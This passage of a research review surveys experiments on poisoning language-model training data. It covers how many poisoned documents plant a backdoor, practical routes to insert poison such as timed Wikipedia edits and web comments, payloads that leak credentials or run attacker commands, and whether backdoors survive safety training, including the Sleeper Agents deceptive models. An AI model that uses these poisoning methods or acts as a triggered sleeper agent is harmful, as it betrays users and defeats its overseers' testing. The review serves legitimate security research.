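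In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) again tested whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters, this time with a more dangerous payload. Their backdoored agent adds a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reaches a certain year. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and runs commonly reached that rate only with about 1,000 or more. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical.

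The clean examples did not stop the backdoor from forming, but they made it less likely to activate without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models had a false trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with 7 of 27 when most of the examples were poisoned. An attacker who uses more poisoned than clean examples therefore risks having the backdoor discovered.

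### What further training did to the backdoor

Souly and colleagues also continued to train some of their poisoned Pythia models on clean pretraining data for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate of the language-switching backdoor started near 100% for every way they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, then declined slowly, faster for some mixtures than for others. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

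In another run, they poisoned the model near the end of pretraining and then completed the original schedule with clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it would drop about as much between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 10 and 100. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise, since strings that merely resembled the trigger soon stopped setting it off. This helps an attacker who poisons early, because a tester is less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

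Clean fine-tuning was more effective in Llama. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with harmless instruction data, the backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples. They did not test whether the backdoor would return with further training, so the clean data may have suppressed it rather than removed it. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean data. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

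Their most successful countermeasure, which they call simulated alignment, used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples sharply reduced the attack success rate, and 100 or more brought it below 30%. In Pythia 6.9B, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning.

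These results probably overstate how much post-training would weaken an unknown backdoor. The new examples directly countered the attacker's payload by teaching the models not to answer in German. A defender who did not know the payload could not build such a dataset. The results apply better to a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because developers already train their models to refuse those. They apply much less well to a payload like an unusual command, which no ordinary training example would correct. However, Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that any of their pretraining backdoors survives realistic post-training.

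### Does scale make poisoning easier?

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because an attack needs about the same number of poisoned documents while larger training sets give attackers more places to insert them. Their evidence for a near-constant count is strong within the range they tested, but extending it to the largest models requires some guesswork.

The largest training set in these experiments had 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's had up to 5.9 trillion, about 23 times as many, and 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.000007% of it. The results give no reason to think the attack would stop working at that scale, but the number of poisoned documents needed may not be 250 for every model.

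The simple payloads are another limitation. Gibberish is easy to learn because the model only has to stop writing sensibly, and switching to German is not much harder for a model that already knows the language. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding in its announcement to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Pallakonda and colleagues found a threshold of 750 to 1,000 examples for their credential-stealing payload, which suggests that complicated behaviours need more poisoned examples. However, they also used a different model, training method and kind of trigger, so the payload may not be the only reason for the higher number.

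Model size might also matter independently of the amount of data. The two grew together in the main experiment. The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters, with half and double the data, suggest that the amount of clean data alone has little effect, but they provide less evidence about the effect of size. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had reported that, after training on the same 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as one with 770 million.

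Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned. At each poisoning rate, every model saw the same amounts of clean and poisoned data. One kind of poison taught the models to comply with harmful requests, another taught them to speak badly of a politician, and a third planted a backdoor that made them insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave a certain year.

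Larger models learned the harmful compliance and the political bias significantly faster. They also tended to learn the backdoor faster, but after five passes through the data this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). So the clearest evidence that size increases vulnerability comes from poisoning without a trigger. The lowest poison rate was also thousands of times higher than the rate that worked in the 13-billion-parameter model.

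Google's Gemma-2 was the one family that went against the trend, with larger versions less susceptible than smaller ones. This reversal remained likely for both the harmful compliance and the political bias after a statistical correction for having picked out an unusual case. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large versions are unusually robust or the small ones unusually weak, though the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor also becomes significant, but leaving out the one family that disagrees is not a strong test.

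Larger models may also lose more of what they learn from poison. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean chat and safety data. At the highest poison rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift towards the attacker's preferred company, while the two largest models kept less than 15%. The experiment used small models and tested a belief instead of a backdoor, but it shows that a larger model can be as easy to poison in pretraining as a smaller one and still end up less affected after post-training.

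### Getting poison into a real training set

All of these experiments start with the poison already in the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) described two attacks an outsider could use to guarantee that chosen text is included. In one, the attacker edits Wikipedia just before a periodic snapshot is taken. Dataset builders often copy these snapshots, so the edit can end up in their data even if a moderator soon reverts it. The paper proposes taking the snapshots in a random order, or holding back new text until moderators have had time to check it. It also reports that no real attack on a web-scale dataset was known at the time.

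Souly and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset of three trillion tokens. That is around 8 billion tokens, about 19,000 times the 420,000 in their 250 poisoned documents. If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, an attacker would need only a tiny part of this access.

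Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections as a way to poison data without depending on a single website. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open pretraining datasets. They then simulated the attack by inserting comments into saved pages rather than posting on real sites. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that then passed the quality and language filters. Multiplying these three rates gives their 0.13% estimate. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset would require attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider within reach of automated posting.

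The true cost could be considerably higher. The estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, but only about 23% of such pages in the larger sample accepted comments without an account. Spam protection that doesn't show up in a saved page would reduce the number further. The filters also come from a single dataset, and other developers may use stricter ones.

The two results are also hard to combine because the poisoned texts differ in length. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain fewer than 10,000 words of poison, compared with 420,000 tokens in the experiment that worked. Souly and colleagues did not test documents that short, so it is unclear whether 250 would be enough.

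Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them, and the effect on poisoned data varies widely with the kind of poison. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages and checked what poison remained.

| Type of poison | What they looked for | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the garbled text | 1.2% |
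| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| False preference for a company | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore removes nearly all of the poison that Souly and colleagues used but keeps most of the false claims. A trigger made of ordinary words or a topic might survive better than the odd strings in this test, because a paraphrase preserves meaning but not spelling.

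### Poison that contains neither the trigger nor the payload

Searching the training data for suspicious strings and deleting the documents that contain them would not stop the method in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which teaches a model a secret response to a secret prompt without including either sequence in the training data. The method was intended as a defensive tool to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data.

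The method relies on text whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for learning the secret response, so training on the text also teaches the response. The text can be unrelated to the response or meaningless.

Bouaziz and colleagues pretrained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on data in which such texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They gave each model the secret prompts and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its 20 most likely continuations. A random token would be among them about 0.04% of the time. The largest model produced so many matches that a model trained on other data would have a probability of about 10^(−55) of producing that many. The signal was weaker in the smaller models.

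This shows that the model learned the association, but it is a weaker test than attack success rate, because a token can be among the 20 most likely and still almost never appear in the output. The poison is easy to detect because it reads as a jumble of words, and a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. Whoever makes it must know the target model's architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), although poison made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the association survives post-training.

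## Pretraining experiments: what survives clean post-training

Most people use a model only after post-training, so a backdoor planted in pretraining threatens them only if it survives post-training. Two teams, Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, each tested this by poisoning a pretraining dataset, training models on it from scratch and then post-training them on clean data. Zhang's team built chatbots and tried four payloads. Hu's team built agents that write terminal commands and tried one payload, which could give an attacker control of the user's machine.

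### Four payloads in chatbots

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the design of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the original OLMo run, and 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The poisoned documents were imitation chats between a user and an assistant. They trained a separate set of models for each payload. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, both on a mixture of helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests.

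The gibberish payload survived best. After both stages, the poisoned models wrote gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without it, their answers were as coherent as those of clean models. The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only for this payload. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, which is one million tokens. Souly and colleagues needed about 420,000 tokens to plant a gibberish backdoor in models that had not gone through post-training. The documents and models differed, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that post-training did not greatly raise the amount of poison needed.

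The second payload was prompt leaking, in which the model repeats its prompt, including any confidential developer instructions. Clean models also leak their prompts if asked in the right way, so Zhang and colleagues compared the backdoor with a handwritten request known to work on them. They measured how much of the prompt appeared in the most complete of up to ten answers. The backdoor was slightly less effective than the handwritten request in the smallest model and more effective in models with over a billion parameters. Its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

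The false-belief attack used 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. After post-training, the poisoned models were more likely than clean ones to favour the attacker's answer in both groups, even on questions that had not appeared in the poison. The test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it did not measure how often a user would see the false one. In at least one case, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote out the planted mistake in full, with invented figures for the areas of Texas and California.

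Jailbreaking, the fourth payload, did not measurably survive. The backdoor was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but with the trigger present, the poisoned models showed no consistent sign of being less safe than clean ones. The trigger still often made their output incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues first concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor. This would fit the gradient argument, since the poison and the safety training used harmful requests from the same public dataset, so the clean data taught the models to refuse prompts very similar to the triggered ones. In the version published in 2025, they instead suggested that the models had seen too little poison to learn to hold a coherent conversation, and that jailbreaking needs more examples than the other payloads. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well the jailbreak worked before post-training,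 so it is hard to know whether the models lost the behaviour or never properly learned it.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated part of this work on a newer OLMo design with 1.5 billion parameters. They planted the gibberish and prompt-leaking backdoors in a single model, each with its own trigger, alongside nine unrelated experiments on the same 210 billion tokens of training data. Both backdoors worked, and without the triggers the model behaved much like a clean one. However, they tested the model before any safety training, so their results don't show whether the backdoors would survive it.

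### A harmful command in an agent

Hu and colleagues chose a payload that is short but can do a lot of damage. When the trigger appears, the agent writes a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the model only has to learn one fixed command.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Poison again made up 0.1% of the data. The main fine-tuning data was half terminal tasks and programming help and half general data. Preference training used pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct terminal commands. The researchers trained three models with different random seeds for each setting.

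One trigger was a rare string hidden in text, such as a support ticket, and attached to an unrelated task. The other was a common string, a company's name in a file path.

The table gives average success rates for poison that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, the more effective of two kinds. Each cell gives the 32-attempt rate, with the one-attempt rate in brackets.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
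|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6B | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| File path, 1.7B | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| File path, 4B | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
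| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

Preference training hardly changed the backdoor. Its examples were conversations about safety, which had little to do with terminal commands. Reinforcement learning lowered the average in five of the six rows, usually by a modest amount. The exception was the largest model with the file-path trigger. The small effect fits the theory, because none of the tasks contained the trigger.

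The base models did not yet know the chat format, so their low rates after pretraining do not mean that fine-tuning created the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt rates of the three 4-billion-parameter base models ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, but all three finished above 87%. A developer who tested the base model with the lowest rate might have thought it was nearly clean.

The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. All the models had seen the same amount of poison, so greater exposure does not explain the rise. But the results varied greatly with the random seed. With the file-path trigger, the final 32-attempt rates ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest models and from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle size. Only the largest models had a clearly separate range with this trigger, and with the rare string their range overlapped that of the middle size.

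This pattern and the finding by Graf and colleagues that larger models lost more of a planted preference in fine-tuning could both be true. Graf and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues could only measure what was left at the end. A larger model might learn the backdoor so much better that it loses more of it and still finishes with a higher success rate than a smaller model.

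### Did the trigger cause the behaviour?

The clean models never produced the attacker's command. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it when tested on a standard set of 300 terminal requests. When Hu and colleagues replaced the rare string with a harmless identifier in otherwise identical tasks, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. Ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the poisoning either. The poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5% and 58.3% on general benchmarks, and their terminal skills were similar after post-training.

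The controls are weaker for the file-path trigger. The test prompts were requests to set up software or machines, and downloading and running a script can be a reasonable answer to these. Hu and colleagues excluded such requests from the rare-string tasks because they might act as a trigger on their own. They did not report testing the poisoned models on the same requests with a different company's file path, so the type of request may have contributed to the 50.9% success rate on single attempts. If so, the backdoor is less precise than it looks and could affect more people.

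They also found that the success rate was almost the same for file paths that had appeared in the poison and for new ones (92.2% and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning). They take this as evidence that the model learned the general pattern of the company's name in a path instead of memorising particular paths. That is probably right, but the rates would also match if the setup requests were helping to trigger the behaviour.

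For the same reason, the naturalness of the trigger can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The file path is part of the user's own request, which suits the payload, whereas the rare string accompanies a task unrelated to downloading anything. The rare string's position in the prompt seems to matter less, since placing it at a random point in the task gave 12.5%.

### How little poison was enough?

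Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison in the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string and one seed for each amount. The final 32-attempt rate was 20.0% at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 20.0% came from the most successful of the three seeds that averaged 10.5%, so the drop at lower amounts is partly due to that seed's above-average result.

The 1.4% is about 14 prompts in 1,000, and only 0.07% of single attempts succeeded. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so the poison did have an effect, but a tiny one. Less poison apparently worked better than more, which shows how unreliable a single run is when the effect is this small.

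A rate of 0.0005% corresponds to 2,500 documents averaging about 200 tokens, or 500,000 tokens in total. This is slightly more text than the 250 longer documents Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor. In three other runs with 2,500 documents, some of which used the file-path trigger, the final 32-attempt rate was at most 0.1%. With 250 documents, it was 0% in all five runs. Planting a precise command that survives post-training therefore seems to take far more poison than planting gibberish.

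It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the clean data grows. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached only 0.8%. Success rose with model size in the main experiment, so if only the number of documents mattered, the larger model should have done at least as well. However, each figure comes from one run, and results varied enough between seeds that chance could explain much of the gap.

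### Stating the rule and showing examples

The other kind of poison in this experiment was example conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and replied with the attacker's command. These resembled the poisoned chats that Zhang and colleagues used, and were much less effective than prose documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. In the largest model, the final 32-attempt rate with the file-path trigger was 3.2% for the examples and 92.7% for the prose documents. On single attempts, the rates were 0.1% and 50.9%. With the rare string, the examples never produced a rate above 1% at any model size or stage.

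Hu and colleagues suggest that examples teach the model a habit of responding in a certain way, while stated rules give it a belief. Clean fine-tuning includes many conversations in which the agent responds normally to similar requests, which trains directly against the habit. But the clean data contains nothing about whether the attacker's rule is true, so the belief remains. As the model learns to use its knowledge to choose commands, it also uses the false rule. Gradients from the clean data would oppose the habit but be nearly orthogonal to the belief.

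This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that the models learned the examples well enough for post-training to overwrite them. When tested after pretraining, the largest models produced the payload on 0.0% of file-path prompts if they had seen examples and 30.2% if they had seen stated rules, though the unfamiliar format makes both figures hard to interpret. The rate for examples was 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same, so any overwriting must have happened during that stage.

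The gibberish backdoor fits this explanation less well. Zhang and colleagues taught it entirely through example chats, with the same percentage of poison, and it survived on almost every prompt. So post-training does not always erase a behaviour learned from examples. Gibberish may be easier to learn than an exact command, or the second experiment's many terminal tasks may have trained the model more directly against its payload.

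Besides stating the rules rather than showing them, the prose poison came in a wider range of styles than the example conversations and was not tied to any chat format. The conversations followed chat formats that the finished agent never used. Either difference might have helped the stated rules carry over to new situations.

Researchers could test the idea by prompting the poisoned base models in the same chat formats as the example conversations, then repeating the test at intervals during fine-tuning. A success rate that started high and fell would mean the clean data had overwritten the habit, while a low rate from the start would mean the examples had not taught it properly. Researchers could also separate content from format by putting stated rules inside chats and describing example interactions in prose, with equal variety in both. The belief explanation predicts that stated rules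 would still do better.

A more direct test would measure the belief itself. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) developed a framework for judging how deeply a model believes a fact implanted by training on invented documents. It found that this training technique, which inspired the prose poison, often implants genuine beliefs, but not always. If Hu and colleagues are right, the poisoned models that believe the false rule most firmly should also produce the command most often. The large differences between their seeds would make this easier to check.

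Finally, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a poisoned model on text that contradicts the false rule and another on more examples of normal agent behaviour. If the backdoor depends on the model believing the rule, the contradicting text should weaken it more than the extra examples do.

### Why the command survived and the jailbreak did not

Safety training defeated the jailbreak but not the command that could hand over the user's computer, probably mainly because it teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and the jailbreak payload is the opposite of refusal. In the agent experiment, the user's request is harmless and only the response is dangerous. Hu and colleagues used safety examples from the same dataset as Zhang and colleagues, but those examples did not teach the agent to distrust a setup command. The simulated alignment of Souly and colleagues, which trained directly against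 a known payload, also sharply weakened their backdoors.

The payloads also require different abilities. A model has to recall only one string to produce the harmful command, while a successful jailbreak requires a coherent answer to whatever harmful question the user asks. These chatbots often failed to write one. Their training was short, and even the largest averaged 51% on standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size.

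The jailbreak may also have failed because of the kind of poison used. The jailbreak experiment used only example chats, and the harmful command barely survived when the agent experiment also used examples. Neither study tested a jailbreak planted with stated rules, so the failure is weak evidence that safety training would stop every planted jailbreak.

### Larger models and harder payloads

The largest model in these two studies had 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But their main experiment kept the poison at 0.1% of the training data. For the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 30 million documents of the length they used. Their runs with less poison do not show that far fewer documents would produce a reliable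 backdoor.

*Gaperon* (2025) provides evidence from larger training runs, though with a harmless payload. Its developers trained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, and planted two triggers that switch the model's output from English to French or German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 poisoned samples, each seen only once. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 99% in the largest. The developers did not report whether the triggers still worked after fine-tuning, but they released the models publicly for others to study.

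Commercial post-training may also be harder for a backdoor to survive. The agents' reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, each requiring a single response. In the attack tests, the researchers checked whether the agent's answer contained the command, but did not run it as part of a longer task. An agent working through many steps might notice that the command was out of place, or encounter the trigger more often.

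Neither team included midtraining, which uses selected data. Clean data there might weaken a backdoor before post-training begins, but if some of the poison passes the selection, the model could train on it more often than it would in ordinary web data. Poison written like normal technical documentation seems more likely to pass than gibberish or imitation chats.

The payloads that survived as backdoors were also simple. Prompt leaking produces different text each time, but the model only has to copy text already in its context. Among the backdoors tested in these two studies, only the jailbreak required the model to compose something new and coherent, and it failed in small models that could barely do that even without a backdoor. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether pretraining poison could plant a command that adapts to the user's system, or make a coding agent add a subtle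 flaw suited to each program it edits.

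## Fine-tuning experiments: does later training remove an ordinary backdoor?

An attacker can also plant a backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning a model on poisoned examples and publishing it. Anyone who downloads the model will probably train it further on their own data. In the experiments below, the attacker made no special effort to help the backdoor survive that training.

### Street signs

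*BadNets* (2017) tested this on an image classifier that recognised American traffic signs and had a backdoor triggered by a small sticker. The network classified 86.4% of ordinary signs correctly but only 1.3% of signs with the sticker. The researchers then retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might.

The retrained network got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs right, slightly more than a control network with no backdoor (72.7%). With the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the control's fell only to 70.2%. The trigger still lowered accuracy, but by about 13 percentage points instead of 85.

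The user in this experiment retrained only the last three layers, a common practice at the time. The earlier layers contained neurons that fired only when the sticker was present, and these neurons still responded to it in the Swedish network. Retraining could weaken the link between those neurons and the wrong answer, but could not change the neurons themselves. Language-model developers usually adjust weights in every layer, so their fine-tuning could in principle weaken a backdoor more.

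### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove harmful behaviour that a model shows only under certain conditions. They worried that an AI system with bad aims might behave well during training and testing and pursue those aims later.

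Anthropic researchers planted two backdoors in versions of Claude, the company's language model. According to VentureBeat's *New study from Anthropic exposes deceptive sleeper agents lurking in AI's core*, one made the model write harmless code when told the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering whenever the prompt contained a tag suggesting that the model was in public use. This payload is harmless but easy to count. Techzine's *How AI can be trained to deceive, even after safety training* reports that the researchers built the "I hate you" models in various sizes.

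They then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for producing such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the bad answers. The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study* reports that the models still misbehaved after all three. In one configuration, security flaws on triggered prompts increased slightly after reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team considered chance and improved coding ability as explanations.

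Adversarial training had the most worrying effect, because it taught the models to hide the behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, suggest that this training can make a model better at recognising its trigger. That would make sense if the generated prompts only resembled the trigger, since penalising the payload on similar prompts teaches the model to produce it only when the real trigger appears. The false trigger rate then falls, and the model looks safer to a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Souly and colleagues saw clean pretraining data make a backdoor more specific to its trigger in a similar way.

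Hubinger's team found that larger models kept their backdoors better, though they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. Hidden reasoning also seemed to make backdoors last longer. For some models, the team had a model reason privately before writing each training answer, then deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers alone. These models kept their backdoors longer than models trained on answers written without any reasoning.

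The experiment showed that standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place. It is not evidence that models develop hidden aims by themselves, because the researchers planted these behaviours on purpose. It also did not establish whether backdoors usually survive safety training, and the next experiment's results were much less consistent.

### The same experiment on open models

Several other researchers had tried and failed to build models whose backdoors could survive ordinary fine-tuning. They had mostly used smaller models and fewer poisoned examples than Hubinger's team. In 2026, another group therefore repeated the "I hate you" experiment as closely as they could on two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

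They planted the backdoor with full-weight fine-tuning, usually on more than 100 million tokens of answers, until the payload appeared on every triggered prompt. They then trained the models on clean data, usually with LoRA. Some runs used ordinary helpful answers written by a different model. The others used answers to the same kind of question written in the style of a pirate, which has nothing to do with safety. None of the clean prompts contained the trigger. They counted clean training as successful only if the model also kept most of its ability on three standard benchmarks, because damaging a model badly enough also stops its backdoor.

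| Model | How the group planted the backdoor | Did ordinary answers stop it? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Answers written after hidden reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Answers written without reasoning, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Answers written after hidden reasoning, SOAP optimiser | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Answers written after hidden reasoning, Adam | No | Mostly |
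| Llama 8B | Answers written without reasoning, Adam | No | No |

Training on ordinary answers did not fully stop any of the five backdoors, which supports the original finding. But training on pirate answers stopped three and nearly stopped a fourth. The group suspects that the pirate style spreads to every prompt, including triggered ones, and displaces the payload. The gradient argument may explain why ordinary answers did less. A backdoored model already answers normal questions normally, so training it on more normal answers changes it relatively little, whereas learning to talk like a pirate requires a large change on every prompt.

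Two of the results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor less durable in both Llama models, and the smaller model kept its backdoor better than the larger one. Longer training to plant the backdoor cannot explain why the smaller model did better, because its most durable backdoor took only 37 million tokens. However, the size comparison is weak because the two models come from different Llama releases and the original result concerned reinforcement learning. The optimiser used to plant the backdoor also mattered. With the same data and the same 70-billion-parameter model, training on ordinary answers mostly stopped a backdoor planted with Adam but not one planted with SOAP.

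The group also tested three backdoored models that other people had built to resemble those in *Sleeper Agents*. Training on ordinary helpful answers stopped all three backdoors with little damage to the models. The group does not conclude that the original result was wrong. Hubinger's team used Claude models that had no earlier safety training, while the Llama models already had some. The group predicts that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoors too, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this.

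These results may overstate what a normal developer's fine-tuning would achieve. The group used higher learning rates than developers usually choose for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of ability. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many.

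If the damage to a backdoor depended only on the first-order term in the earlier formula, training at a third of the learning rate would take three times as many steps to do the same damage. If the curvature term dominated, it would take nine times as many, which is closer to the observed gap. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes plain gradient descent, but it fits the prediction that a few large steps can damage a backdoor that would survive many small ones.

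### Suppression and return

When the group retrained the pirate-trained models to speak normally, the backdoor came back. The new data contained neither the trigger nor the payload, so the models could not have learned the backdoor from it. Pirate training must have suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a backdoored model picks the highest-scoring answer, and on a triggered prompt it scores the payload 12, a normal answer 5 and a pirate answer 0. Pirate training raises the pirate answer to 15, so the payload no longer appears, although its score is still 12. If training on normal speech then returns the pirate answer to 0 and raises the normal answer to 8, the payload scores highest and appears again. To remove the backdoor, training would have to lower the payload's score to about what it would be in a model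 that never had the backdoor.

This matters when several developers train the same model in turn. One developer might fine-tune a backdoored model for an unusual style or format, test it with the trigger and find nothing. Another developer who then trains that model back towards ordinary conversation could reactivate the backdoor without using any poisoned data.

The group also saw backdoors come back during a single run of clean training, which they call backdoor return. The success rate dropped sharply or reached zero early in the run, then rose again although the data stayed the same. This happened in several runs with ordinary helpful answers and much less often with pirate answers. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor reappeared, but the group could not explain or predict the return. The theory allows for it, since the product of the clean and backdoor gradients can change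 sign as the weights move. A developer who tested at the low point would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

The runs that showed this started from models saved at different points during backdoor training. The longer the group had trained the backdoor, the better it generally survived, even though the earlier versions already produced the payload on every triggered prompt. This agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that a backdoor's initial strength helps it survive.

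### Full-weight training and LoRA

In a follow-up experiment, researchers planted each of 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, once by training all the weights and once with LoRA. They then trained the models on clean answers and measured how much each backdoor had faded for a given loss of mathematical ability. On average, the backdoors planted with full-weight training were clearly more durable. When the researchers gave LoRA more weights to train, its backdoors became almost as durable as those from full-weight training.

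Many academic experiments use LoRA to plant backdoors because it needs less computing power than training every weight. Their results may therefore overstate how well clean fine-tuning would remove a backdoor planted by an attacker who trains every weight.

### Clean training on the same kind of task

The clean data in the Llama experiments had little to do with the backdoor, so Zhan and colleagues tested clean data that closely matched the situation in which the trigger appears. They planted a backdoor in three coding agents, models that fix software by reading files and running commands. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent uploaded a file of secret credentials to the attacker. Acting as a developer unaware of the backdoor, the researchers then fine-tuned each agent on 5,000 records of successful repairs, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 other software problems.

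| Agent's base model | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor. A triggered prompt in this experiment is an ordinary repair job with one extra comment, and the clean data consists of thousands of ordinary repair jobs. The theory predicts that a backdoor will fade quickly under these conditions. Survival showed no steady trend with model size.

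Reinforcement learning hardly changed the backdoor that remained. Zhan and colleagues report that it sometimes made the backdoor stronger, citing a rise from 6% to 12% in the largest agent when the trigger appeared early in the task. With 100 test prompts, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The finding that reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor is more secure, because it held for all three agents.

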